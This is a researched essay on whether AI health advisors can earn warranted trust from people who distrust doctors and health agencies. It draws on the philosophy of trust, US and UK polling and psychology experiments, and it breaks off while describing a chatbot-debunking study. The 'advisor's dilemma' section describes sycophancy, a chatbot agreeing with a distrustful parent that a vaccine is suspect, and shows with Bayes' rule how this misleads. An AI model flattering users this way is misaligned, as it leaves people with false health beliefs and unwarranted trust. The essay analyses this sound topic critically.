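# Can AI advisors earn warranted trust from people who distrust human experts?

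## What is warranted trust, and what would an AI advisor have to do to earn it?

An AI advisor is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, that someone consults about what to believe or do. People ask these systems about symptoms, medicines, money and the law, and some of them have little faith in the doctors, scientists and public agencies that would otherwise answer them. For example, a parent who does not believe the national health agency might ask a chatbot whether the measles vaccine is safe for a one-year-old, and within seconds get a polite reply with many reasons. Whether the parent should believe the reply depends on when it is reasonable to take someone else's word, and on how the trust a source deserves differs from the trust it gets. Philosophers argued over both questions long before chatbots existed.

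### Taking someone else's word

In philosophy, testimony is what one person tells another, considered as a source of knowledge, including street directions and textbooks as well as what witnesses say in court. The parent has hardly any other way to get an answer. To find out first-hand how often a vaccine harms children, the parent would need thousands of children who had received it, a comparable group who had not, years of follow-up and the statistical training to interpret the results.

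Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that everyone holds most of their beliefs without having the evidence for them. The paper opens with a list of Hardwig's own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that the car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. Hardwig had the evidence for none of them and could never have gathered it for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short". Hardwig argued that such beliefs can still be reasonable, because a layperson, B, has good reason to believe a claim if B has good reason to believe that an expert, A, has good reason to believe it. B may never have looked into the matter, may lack the talent to do so, and may not even be able to follow A's evidence. If that made B irrational, Hardwig points out, people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

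Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics article with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data, and five groups in different places measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they needed. In an article like this, many authors do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

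Hardwig concludes from this that laypeople cannot rationally refuse to defer to those they accept as experts, but he allows an exception that fits the parent fairly well. A layperson may refuse on the ground that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake for fear of losing standing, or is covering for colleagues. These charges matter more coming from a layperson than from a fellow expert, because a physicist who suspects a colleague of bias can test the colleague's argument and the parent cannot. So a parent who thinks the health agency is protecting itself has a legitimate kind of reason to refuse, though the charge may still be false. Philosophers have since proposed tests that a novice can use to choose between rival experts.

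But refusing one expert does not make the parent able to judge alone. Hardwig notes that people check on experts by asking other experts, which only lengthens the chain of people they rely on. A parent who leaves the agency for a chatbot still depends on someone else's word and has to decide how much to trust it.

### Trust, reliance and distrust

People rely on many things they do not trust. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) illustrates the difference with Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. For Baier, to trust people is to rely on their good will, accepting that they could do harm without expecting them to. Reliance can continue after trust is lost. A shopper who hears that someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves may keep buying there, relying on the new security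 guards and the shopkeeper's wish for profit.

Baier also treats trust as a relation in which A trusts B with a particular thing, C. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the intention was kind, because the parents entrusted the babysitter only with the child's care. The same limit would apply to a chatbot when a parent asks it for information about a vaccine, because the parent has not asked it to manage the decision.

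Katherine Hawley, a later philosopher of trust, replaced the good will in Baier's account with commitment. She rejected the idea that motives separate trust from reliance, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. On her definitions, quoted in D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust*, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone else comes to count on the leftovers. The colleague owes no apology for finishing the meal one day. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* adds the case of a doctor who never undertook to prescribe opioids. The patient has no ground for distrust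 if the doctor suggests another treatment, but would have one if the doctor failed to work for the patient's health.

On Hawley's account, the parent distrusts the agency because it has a commitment to tell the public the truth about vaccines and the parent does not count on it to do so. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) reports that Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance holds for groups, which include agencies. But people do speak of distrusting agencies and feel let down by them.

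Distrust is also more than a lack of trust. D'Cruz calls the two attitudes contraries, meaning that a person can't hold both about the same matter but can hold neither. Someone may neither trust nor distrust a colleague's financial advice because they have seen no evidence either way. A parent new to chatbots may likewise neither trust nor distrust the chatbot while firmly distrusting the agency. The chatbot would then have less to overcome than an advisor the parent already distrusts.

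How far distrust spreads depends on what it is about. A householder who doubts an electrician's skill may still let the same person do the plumbing. Doubts about the electrician's honesty or concern for the customer tend to extend to the plumbing too. Distrust also doesn't require a definite prediction. D'Cruz gives the example of a patient who suspects a doctor of being open to drug companies' money without expecting any particular lapse. This kind of distrust is hard to answer with a fact about one vaccine, and when it is directed at an agency, it can spread to whatever looks connected with that agency.

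More trust is not good in itself. In the 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill rejects it as a goal and cites the people who trusted too much and placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, O'Neill remarks that badly placed trust is valuable to people whose business is deceiving others. For O'Neill, the proper aim is for people to place and refuse trust intelligently. That puts trustworthiness first, meaning the qualities of a source that make trust in it well placed, whether or not anyone trusts it. O'Neill argues elsewhere that polls of how much people trust a profession are useful to those who want to influence the public, but a person deciding whom to believe needs evidence of honesty, competence and reliability.

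### Can anyone trust a machine?

If trust needs good will or a commitment, it may make no sense to trust a chatbot, as Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust*. Ryan breaks trust between people into five components: confidence that the other will do something, belief in their competence, vulnerability to what they do, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about their motive. AI can satisfy the first three. On Ryan's view, it cannot betray anyone, because it feels nothing towards the user and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. Users can only predict what it will do from its past performance, which Ryan calls reliance. Ryan compares this to working for a sexist employer who treats women on the staff properly only for fear of the law. The women can rely on the employer's conduct but have no reason to trust the employer. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility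 away from the companies that build it.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, reaches the same conclusion about medicine and worries that patients who must rely on AI for medical decisions will have less trust in the clinic. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that medical AI can be trusted under at least one philosophical account of trust.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in AI specifically. A user trusts an AI model to keep a "contract", meaning some specific behaviour the user expects, if the user believes the model can keep it and accepts the risk that it will not. The definition does not require good will. For the parent, the contract might be that the chatbot gives an accurate account of the evidence on measles vaccination.

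The public does not seem to share the philosophers' objection. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a study whose participants found it natural to say they trust an AI but odd to say they trust the moon. The paper distinguishes whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust from whether people treat it as though it could.

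The thinner sense of trust is enough for the parent's problem, so from here on "trust" means relying on an advisor's answer, at some risk, in the belief that the advisor gets such questions right. Anyone persuaded by Ryan can read "warranted trust" as "warranted reliance" without losing anything. Ryan's argument is still useful because it draws attention to the company behind the chatbot. The parent can trust or distrust the company in the full sense, because a company can break its commitments and be held responsible for breaking them.

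### The test for warranted trust

Warranted trust is trust in a source that is reliable on the matter, held for reasons that would weaken if the source became unreliable. For an AI advisor that gives three conditions:

1. The user trusts the advisor.
2. The advisor is reliable on this question.
3. The user's trust would fall if the advisor's reliability fell.

An accurate advisor can fail because people don't believe it. For example, a parent might read a correct summary of the safety studies, decide that the drug companies must have paid for it, and close the window.

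People can also trust an advisor that is wrong about the question they are asking. Suppose the chatbot has explained fevers and rashes well for a year, and the parent now asks about a child with a rare immune disorder, about which it has poor information. Jacovi and colleagues note that a medical model may do well on cases like those in its training data and poorly on unusual ones, even though the task looks the same.

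The last condition, from Jacovi and colleagues' account of warrant, is that trust must depend on how good the model actually is. They imagine a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. The user may well be right about this model, since well-funded developers tend to produce both good-looking interfaces and accurate models. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would remain if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same. A parent who believes a chatbot because it sounds calm and fluent is in the same position, even when all its answers are correct.

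Jacovi and colleagues turn the idea into an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust, secretly make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The more users' trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted. The users must have something at stake, since people who already know the answer are not depending on the model. Outside the laboratory, it would be enough for independent testers to notice a decline in the model and for the parent to hear about it and care.

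Observing even the first condition takes care. Everett and colleagues distinguish between how trustworthy a person thinks a system is, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour, and a person can show one without the others. In one cross-cultural study they cite, people reported less trust in AI moral advisors than in human ones but then shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. A survey answer about trusting chatbots is therefore weak evidence of what the parent will do with the reply.

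Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust, using a doctor as the example. Patients may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, because the reasoning looks sound. Or they may go by results, such as a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a demanding school. Neither source works easily for this parent. The reasoning has to match the user's own idea of sound reasoning, and someone who regards official studies as tainted will not be reassured by a list of them. A single family also cannot see whether a chatbot is right about rare side effects, so someone has to test it for them, and the people qualified to do that are mostly experts.

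### The advisor's dilemma

An AI advisor has two easy ways to respond to the parent. It can agree that the vaccine is suspect, which will probably please the parent and win unwarranted trust. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Or it can repeat the agency's position, which may be accurate but not change the parent's mind.

A little probability shows why both fail. The prior is how probable a person thinks a claim is before hearing the advice. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule joins them: the odds after hearing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. (Hardwig would resist calling an expert's word evidence for the claim itself. The arithmetic needs only that the expert is likelier to say it when it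 is true.)

Say a parent gives the vaccine a 20% chance of being safe, which is odds of 1 to 4. The parent thinks an advisor would answer "safe" 90% of the time if the vaccine were safe and 30% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. If the advisor answers "safe", the odds become 3 to 4, and the parent's estimate rises to about 43%.

Now suppose the advisor repeats what the agency says. The parent believes that the agency would say "safe" 95% of the time whatever the facts, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. The parent's reasoning is valid, so any mistake is in the parent's opinion of the agency.

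A flattering advisor would tell this parent "unsafe" whether or not the vaccine was safe, so the ratio really is 1, and the parent's estimate of the chance that it is safe should again stay at 20%. But a parent who mistakes the flattery for honest judgement, and assumes the advisor says "unsafe" three times as often when a vaccine is unsafe, will lower that estimate to about 8% without any evidence.

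Raising the same parent's confidence in a vaccine's safety from 20% to 80% with a single answer would take a ratio of 16. An advisor that says "safe" for 96% of safe vaccines reaches that ratio only if it says "safe" for no more than 6% of unsafe ones. Doing better on the safe vaccines hardly helps, since 96% can rise only to 100%. The ratio depends almost entirely on how often the advisor would call an unsafe vaccine safe, and a parent who has only ever seen it answer "safe" has very little evidence for estimating that.

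## Do people who distrust experts turn to AI?

A popular explanation for the spread of AI health advice is that many people distrust health agencies and ask chatbots instead. Testing this requires asking the same people how much they trust experts and how much they use and trust AI. Large polls mostly publish those answers separately, so much of the evidence is indirect.

### Trust in scientists, doctors and health agencies

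Most Americans still trust scientists. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reported in January 2026 that 77% of adults are at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest. The share was about 87% when the pandemic began in 2020, and it is now roughly where it was in December 2021. In the *Nature* feature *The surprising truth about trust in science*, Pearson (2026) argues that the data do not support the common belief that trust has collapsed.

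The two US parties have moved apart, however. Pew finds that 90% of Democrats have confidence in scientists, compared with 65% of Republicans. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that this gap is new. In the General Social Survey, which goes back to the 1970s, Republicans trusted science more than Democrats did until the turn of the century, and fell behind only around 2008. Between 2018 and 2021, Republican trust fell by 10 percentage points while Democratic trust rose by 11. The gap grew by 21 points over those years, but the average of the two parties barely changed.

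The essay suggests that politics may not have caused all of this. People who already distrusted science may have moved towards the Republicans, while people who trusted it moved towards the Democrats. The essay also argues that people mostly distrust science when it is in the hands of powerful institutions. For example, vaccines and climate policy divide people, but astronomy doesn't.

British results fit that argument fairly well. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 4,262 UK adults in which 63% rated their trust in scientists at seven or more out of ten and 5% rated it at three or less. But only 42% had high trust in scientists who work in government, and 34% in those who work in private companies.

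People trust their own doctors more than health agencies for much the same reason. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that Americans' confidence in their own providers has held up while their confidence in national health institutions has declined since early 2025. On the polling dashboard of KFF, a US health policy research organisation, a large majority trust their own doctor for health information, but only half trust the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, or the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

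The people who distrust the CDC are also a mixed group. Republican trust in its vaccine information fell steeply during the pandemic. Democratic trust fell later, after Donald Trump's re-election and the appointment of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a vaccine critic, as health secretary. KFF now finds that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans trust the agency. One person may distrust it for overselling the COVID-19 vaccines and another because Kennedy now oversees it. They would probably ask a chatbot different questions, even though they would give a pollster the same answer.

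Trust in science has recently fallen outside the United States. Wellcome (2026), a British health research foundation, surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* (2026), a SciDev.Net article on the results, reports that trust has dropped back to its pre-pandemic level and has fallen most among financially insecure people.

### How many people ask AI about their health?

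Polls taken between October 2025 and June 2026 put the share of American adults who use AI for health at between 20% and about 60%. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,111. KFF polled 1,343 people in February and March (KFF, 2026) and another 2,480 in May (KFF, 2026). The latest poll is a Pew survey of 3,488 adults, reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026).

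| Poll | When | What counts as use | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues (Pew) | October 2025 | Gets health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Raynes and Maese (Gallup) | October–December 2025 | Has used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | Used AI in the past year for physical or mental health | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Uses AI for health at least weekly | 20% |
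| KFF | May 2026 | Uses AI for health at least occasionally | 59% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | June 2026 | Ever uses chatbots for one or more of eight health reasons | 34% |

Most of this spread comes from how the questions were worded. KFF's two polls were less than three months apart, and use is very unlikely to have risen from 32% to 59% in that time. In the earlier poll, KFF asked what people had done in the past year. In the later one, it asked how often they use AI for health and offered "occasionally" as an answer, which 31% chose. Pew's 22% leaves out people who said "rarely", and including them would bring it to about 40%.

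KFF asked the public in June 2024, and again in May 2026, how often they use AI for health. The share who never use it fell from 63% to 41%, and the share who use it at least weekly rose from 13% to 20%. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports the biggest increases among people aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

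People who say they never turn to AI may still be reading its answers. In KFF's spring poll, 68% of adults said they had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, and many search engines now put an AI summary above the results.

### The reasons people give

Most users say they want a quick answer. In KFF's spring poll, 65% of those who had used AI for health called speed a major reason. In the same poll, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, 36% felt more comfortable asking in private, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. Gallup's respondents gave similar answers. PBS's *Why so Americans are using AI for health guidance* reports that about four in ten of them wanted help outside normal business hours.

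Fewer people turn to AI because of cost or poor access to care, but these reasons are more common among younger and poorer users. In the KFF poll, 19% of users gave the cost of a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% reported this lack of access, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. In the Gallup poll, 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

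The reason closest to distrust is in the Gallup poll, where 21% of recent users said they had turned to AI because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored. These users may have given up on doctors, but they could equally want a doctor who listens. Pew's eight reasons and the seven that KFF reports don't include distrust of doctors or agencies, so we can't tell from these polls how many people would have picked it.

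Most people who ask AI about their health still seem to see doctors. Gallup found that 59% of recent users look things up with AI before seeing a doctor and 56% do so afterwards. KFF found that 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health followed up with a provider. But 14% of Gallup's recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days.

The profile of users also doesn't fit well with the idea that distrust of experts draws people to AI. In Pew's June survey, 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, against 23% of people with no more than a high school education. Among upper-income adults, 48% did, against 28% of lower-income adults. But graduates are the people most likely to trust scientists. In a 2023 survey that the essay in Issues in Science and Technology cites, 84% of graduates had confidence in scientists, against 56% of people with no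 more than a high school education. If distrust were the main reason people turned to AI, we would expect graduates to use it less than people with less education. Distrust could still matter within each group, since a graduate who distrusts doctors may use AI more than one who trusts them.

Uninsured people do appear more likely to turn to AI for health information. Pew found in October 2025 that about a third of uninsured adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with about a fifth of insured adults. The difference remained after Pew allowed for age, income and other factors. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults used AI for mental health questions, compared with 14% of insured adults, but it found no gap for physical health.

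### Do people trust AI more than doctors?

Very few surveys suggest that the public as a whole is turning from experts to AI. Pasquini and colleagues found that 85% of Americans get health information from providers at least sometimes, nearly four times the share for chatbots. Of those who got information from providers, 65% called it extremely or very accurate, while 18% of chatbot users said the same of chatbots. Republicans who used providers rated them lower than Democrats did, but 58% still called the information highly accurate. Both parties rated government agencies far lower, with 29% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans who used them calling their information highly accurate.

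KFF's results for AI look much better than Pew's. Among people who had used AI for physical health, 69% trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. But among recent users in Gallup's survey, 33% trusted AI health information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. The response options probably explain part of the difference. Gallup's question (in West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*) has a neutral midpoint, and some people who chose it might have said "a fair amount" in the KFF poll.

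Gallup's result also shows that using AI is poor evidence of trusting it. A third of the people who had recently asked AI about their health distrusted what it told them. They may have checked the answers elsewhere, or had no one else to ask at the time.

Many people who distrust experts probably distrust AI as well. The essay on the politics of science describes a 2024 survey by Edelman, a communications firm, that asked about green energy, AI, gene-based medicine and genetically modified foods. In the United States, right-leaning respondents were 41 points more likely than left-leaning ones to be hesitant about or resistant to these innovations. In another 2024 survey, people who called themselves extremely conservative were the most likely to have no trust in research by technology companies. People who are wary of large institutions in general have no obvious reason to trust the firms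 that build chatbots.

This evidence is still indirect, because right-leaning people don't necessarily distrust doctors, and people who dislike AI as an innovation can still ask a chatbot about a rash. KFF breaks down trust in AI by whether people have used it. Breaking it down by trust in doctors, and separately by trust in the CDC, would come much closer to answering the question.

NORC reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care, but someone can lack a doctor without distrusting doctors.

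### AI use and belief in vaccine myths

The best evidence linking AI use to doubt about official advice comes from KFF's May 2026 poll of 2,480 adults (KFF, 2026). KFF asked them whether they had heard each of four false or unproven claims about vaccines, and whether they thought each was definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false.

| Claim | Have heard it | Definitely or probably true | Definitely true |
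|---|---|---|---|
| Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines have been proven to cause autism | 66% | 26% | 4% |
| COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus | 46% | 27% | 8% |
| mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA | 36% | 24% | 4% |
| The measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 29% | 17% | 3% |

Few people are certain that any of these claims is true. KFF sorted respondents by their answers to all four and found that 55% rejected every claim, firmly or tentatively, while about 8% accepted every one. Another 31%, whom KFF calls the "mixed middle", called some claims true and others false, and answered "probably" at least half the time. This group includes 44% of Republicans, 18% of Democrats, and 45% of the parents who have skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine. An AI advisor's answer could plausibly matter to these people because they have not made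 up their minds.

Among people who use AI for health at least weekly, 35% said the MMR claim was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of people who never use AI for health. The link remained when KFF controlled for factors like age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship. The link was somewhat stronger for social media, with 37% of people who use it for health weekly leaning towards the claim, compared with 16% of those who never do.

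These figures give the share of AI users who believe the false MMR claim. The popular story is about the share of believers who use AI, which can be calculated from the same data. Weekly AI users are 20% of adults, and 35% of them lean towards the claim, so 7% of adults do both. Believers are 26% of adults, so about 27% of them use AI for health every week, compared with about 18% of everyone else. By the same method, nearly a third of believers never use it. Belief in the claim is associated with heavier AI use, but most believers are not regular users.

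KFF found that 16% of adults have no doctor or other provider they trust to answer questions about their own health. Of these, 46% leaned towards believing that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of people with a trusted provider. This association also held after applying the same controls and controlling for insurance coverage.

### Three explanations for the link

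The poll surveyed each person only once, so it can't show whether distrust or AI use came first. Distrust may lead to AI use. A mother who stops believing her paediatrician still has questions about the next vaccination, and she can easily ask a chatbot. KFF reports that weekly AI users were more likely to believe the claims about measles and mRNA vaccines, but does not report this for the claim about COVID-19 deaths, which people without a trusted provider clearly are more likely to believe. If weekly AI users were mostly people who had lost faith in their doctors, they should probably be more likely to believe that claim too, so this is slight evidence against the idea that distrust leads to AI use.

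AI use may instead increase belief in the MMR claim. A chatbot might agree with a leading question, or a user might remember the alarming claim and forget the correction. National trends can't rule this out. Belief was about the same in June 2023 (24%) and May 2026 (26%), but weekly AI use rose by only 7 points between June 2024 and May 2026. Even if weekly use caused the entire 15-point difference in belief, that growth would have raised national belief by about 1 point, which is within KFF's 3-point margin of error.

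Or something else may lead to both. Poor access to care could, because people without a doctor have to get their answers elsewhere and have nobody to correct a rumour. KFF found that 36% of adults without a trusted provider were uninsured, against 7% of those with one. It lists insurance among its controls when discussing trusted providers, but not when discussing AI use. Social media could also play a part. Pasquini and colleagues found that 61% of people who get health information from chatbots at least sometimes also get it from social media, so some of the myths that KFF found among AI users may have come from there.

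All of these could be true at once. For example, a man might lose his insurance, start asking a chatbot about his symptoms, pick up a false claim on social media, and then have less trust in the next doctor he sees.

Panel data, from repeated interviews with the same people, would help separate the explanations. Researchers would start with people who do not yet use AI for health and ask about their trust in doctors and agencies, access to care, social media use and beliefs about vaccines. They would then repeat the questions every few months.

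- If distrust leads to AI use, the distrustful people should take up AI sooner than trusting people with equally good access to care.
- If AI use feeds the belief, people should move towards the myths after they start using AI, and by more than similar people who don't start.
- If poor access drives both, losing a doctor or insurance should come before the change in AI use and the change in belief. Among people whose access stayed the same, the link between the two should mostly disappear.

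Pew and Gallup already draw their samples from standing panels, so they could ask the same people such questions again. The answers would still leave some doubt about whether AI changes what people believe, because other things in their lives change between interviews. A new baby, for instance, might lead a couple to ask a chatbot more questions and to worry more about vaccines. Researchers could test the effect of AI better by randomly assigning some people to talk to a chatbot and comparing them with people who did not.

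## Why might someone who distrusts experts believe a machine?

Experiments can also test why a person who doubts doctors would believe a chatbot. Psychologists have suggested that such people see machines as neutral, or that they shift to AI the trust they have withdrawn from humans. They may also care little about official status, or the conversation itself may persuade them. Much of the research concerns distrust of people in general, so it applies only loosely to a parent who distrusts a health agency.

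### Machines as neutral judges

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge an answer by their general beliefs about machines. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2024) distinguishes a positive version, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, the belief that machines can't make nuanced judgements. A parent using the positive version might think that a chatbot must be giving the plain facts because it has no career to protect and no shares in a drug company.

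Molina and Sundar showed each of 676 Americans a social media post and told them that a new moderation system had either flagged it, as hate speech or as a sign of suicidal thoughts, or left it alone. They also told participants whether an AI, a human or both had made the decision. People who tended to distrust others trusted the AI's decisions more. In Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, Sundar attributes this to the idea that machines are accurate, objective and free of ideological bias. Experienced technology users trusted the AI's decisions less.

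Conservatives also trusted the AI moderator more, although right-leaning Americans were warier of AI in the Edelman survey. Both can be true because someone may dislike AI as an innovation and still prefer it to a human moderator at a social media company. But the researchers measured people's existing distrust rather than varying it experimentally, so something else about distrustful people could explain the pattern. Sorting posts is also very different from advising a parent about a vaccine.

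A stricter test keeps the correction the same and changes only its stated source. *AI Agency in Fact‐Checking* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 506 adults in Beijing. Half read an article that blamed an air crash on a conspiracy involving Boeing and the US government, and half read one claiming that Pfizer was mutating the COVID-19 virus to sell medicines. Each article carried a warning attributed to either an AI or a human fact-checker.

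Participants rated the AI checker higher than the human on qualities such as precision and objectivity (3.49 versus 2.98 out of 5). But they found the articles equally credible whichever checker had issued the warning. Those who saw the AI as more objective were more willing to correct friends who shared such stories, and this link was stronger among people inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Overall, that willingness was almost the same in the two groups (3.09 and 3.06 out of 5). So people can see a machine as neutral without believing it more than a person.

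### Trust that moves from people to AI

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, propose a mechanism they call "deferred trust", in which someone who finds people biased or unreliable turns to AI because they see it as more neutral or competent. Deferred trust is a response to distrust of people, whereas someone could use the machine heuristic without distrusting anyone.

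In one study, 55 psychology and nursing undergraduates at a Colombian university chose between an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest for guidance in 30 scenarios. Some scenarios were factual, such as finding the year the light bulb was invented, and others were emotional or moral, such as wanting revenge on someone. The students chose the adult 35% of the time, the chatbot 28% and the peer 25%. The chatbot was the most popular choice in nine scenarios, mostly factual ones, where it received 74% of the choices.

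The researchers then built statistical models to predict who would choose the AI in three scenarios where it was popular. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it. But the models were not much better than guessing, scoring 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only 55 students, a few different answers could have changed the result.

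The students also had to choose an option from the list. If a student's trust in adults drops from 4 to 2 out of 5 while their trust in AI stays at 3, they will now choose the AI over the adult without trusting it any more than before. A forced choice can therefore show that reliance has shifted to AI without showing that distrust of people improves anyone's opinion of AI. The list also included no doctor, scientist or health agency, so the experiment provides little evidence about distrust of experts.

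### Nurses, chatbots and medical sceptics

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, come closer to the parent's situation. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 US adults health advice attributed to a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. One scenario was about diet and cholesterol, and another about whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Some participants saw advice that fitted common expectations, while others saw accurate but surprising advice, such as eating full-fat dairy and cutting down on carbohydrates. The table gives the average ratings across these two scenarios.

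| Source or type of advice | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Should the patient follow it? (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Expected advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Surprising advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

People found the human nurse's advice more credible than the same advice from either AI. Advice lost about as much credibility for being surprising as it did for coming from an AI. When participants judged whether the patient should follow the advice, surprise mattered about twice as much as the source. Surprise also lowered credibility more when the stakes were higher, by 0.48 points for chest discomfort compared with 0.20 for cholesterol. A chatbot or a nurse may therefore struggle to convince a worried parent of something accurate but unexpected.

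The researchers also measured medical scepticism, using statements like "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent, a measure that covers honesty and lack of bias. Of the evidence here, these results come closest to showing that trust moves from clinicians to AI, but the effect is small. The correlation between scepticism and the AI nurse's rated competence was 0.18, so scepticism accounts for about 3% of the variation in those ratings.

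The average participant still rated the human nurse as clearly more competent. If the trend is linear, only the rare people about 2.5 standard deviations more sceptical than average would rate the two nurses as equally competent. Scepticism also didn't raise ChatGPT's ratings, although ChatGPT is a product people use and the AI nurse was invented for the experiment.

Landrum and colleagues also tested perceived neutrality with a third scenario about whether a woman should freeze her eggs. They expected participants to see the AI's advice as less politically biased than the nurse's, but participants saw no difference.

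### When official status stops counting

Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to believe that powerful groups secretly control events. Roland Imhoff, Pia Lamberty and Olivier Klein studied how it affects trust in different sources. They surveyed 275 people and then ran three experiments with 884 more in the United States and Germany, using accounts of the two world wars. Dolan (2018) reports in *People with a conspiracy mentality show less of a bias* that people low in conspiracy mentality found a professional historian much more credible than an amateur, while people high in it found the two about equally credible.

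Imhoff had expected these people to prefer the unofficial source. Instead, they seemed to ignore who was speaking. To them, in Imhoff's words, "a web blog is as trustworthy as an Oxford scholar." If they treat health information the same way, a health agency would lose its usual advantage over a chatbot. That could explain why someone would consider a chatbot's answer, but not why they would believe it over the agency's, since being unofficial would not make the chatbot more credible to them.

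People who distrust experts may distrust a chatbot too. PsyPost's *People with a higher conspiracy mentality have a general tendency to judge* (2022) describes a study in which Frenken and Imhoff found that people high in conspiracy mentality are more inclined to mistrust strangers on brief first contact, but are no better or worse than others at detecting signs of untrustworthiness. The strangers in that study were human, so we can't be sure that the same people would be as suspicious of an unfamiliar chatbot.

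This explanation also covers only some people who distrust health agencies. Someone who stopped trusting the CDC when Kennedy became health secretary may still think highly of university scientists and their own doctor. That person still values official status but objects to one agency under its current leadership.

### The conversation itself

A chatbot doesn't show impatience, and a parent can ask it the same question five times without embarrassment. It also answers the parent's own question, which a leaflet might not cover. These qualities could matter to the people in the KFF and Gallup polls who wanted privacy or had felt dismissed by a provider.

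Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, give a reason why people might be more open to correction from a machine. Being told that you are wrong can feel like an attack on your freedom to decide, or on your standing in the other person's eyes. People often respond by looking for faults in the message or the person delivering it. They may worry less about losing face in front of a computer, so they should have less to defend when it corrects them.

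The words themselves could also be persuasive, whoever wrote them. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the text from the effect of its stated source in a survey of 142 people. Participants read health information written by either a language model or human professionals, with labels that did not always match the true author. They trusted the language model's text more than the professionals' text, but they trusted text labelled as coming from a human professional more than text labelled as coming from AI. Because participants only read text, the survey can't show whether patience or the chance to ask further questions also increases trust.

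### Does it matter that the speaker is a machine?

If people believe chatbots because they are machines, a chatbot should become less convincing when people think it is human. Earlier work had shown that conversations with AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Each of their 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a two-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

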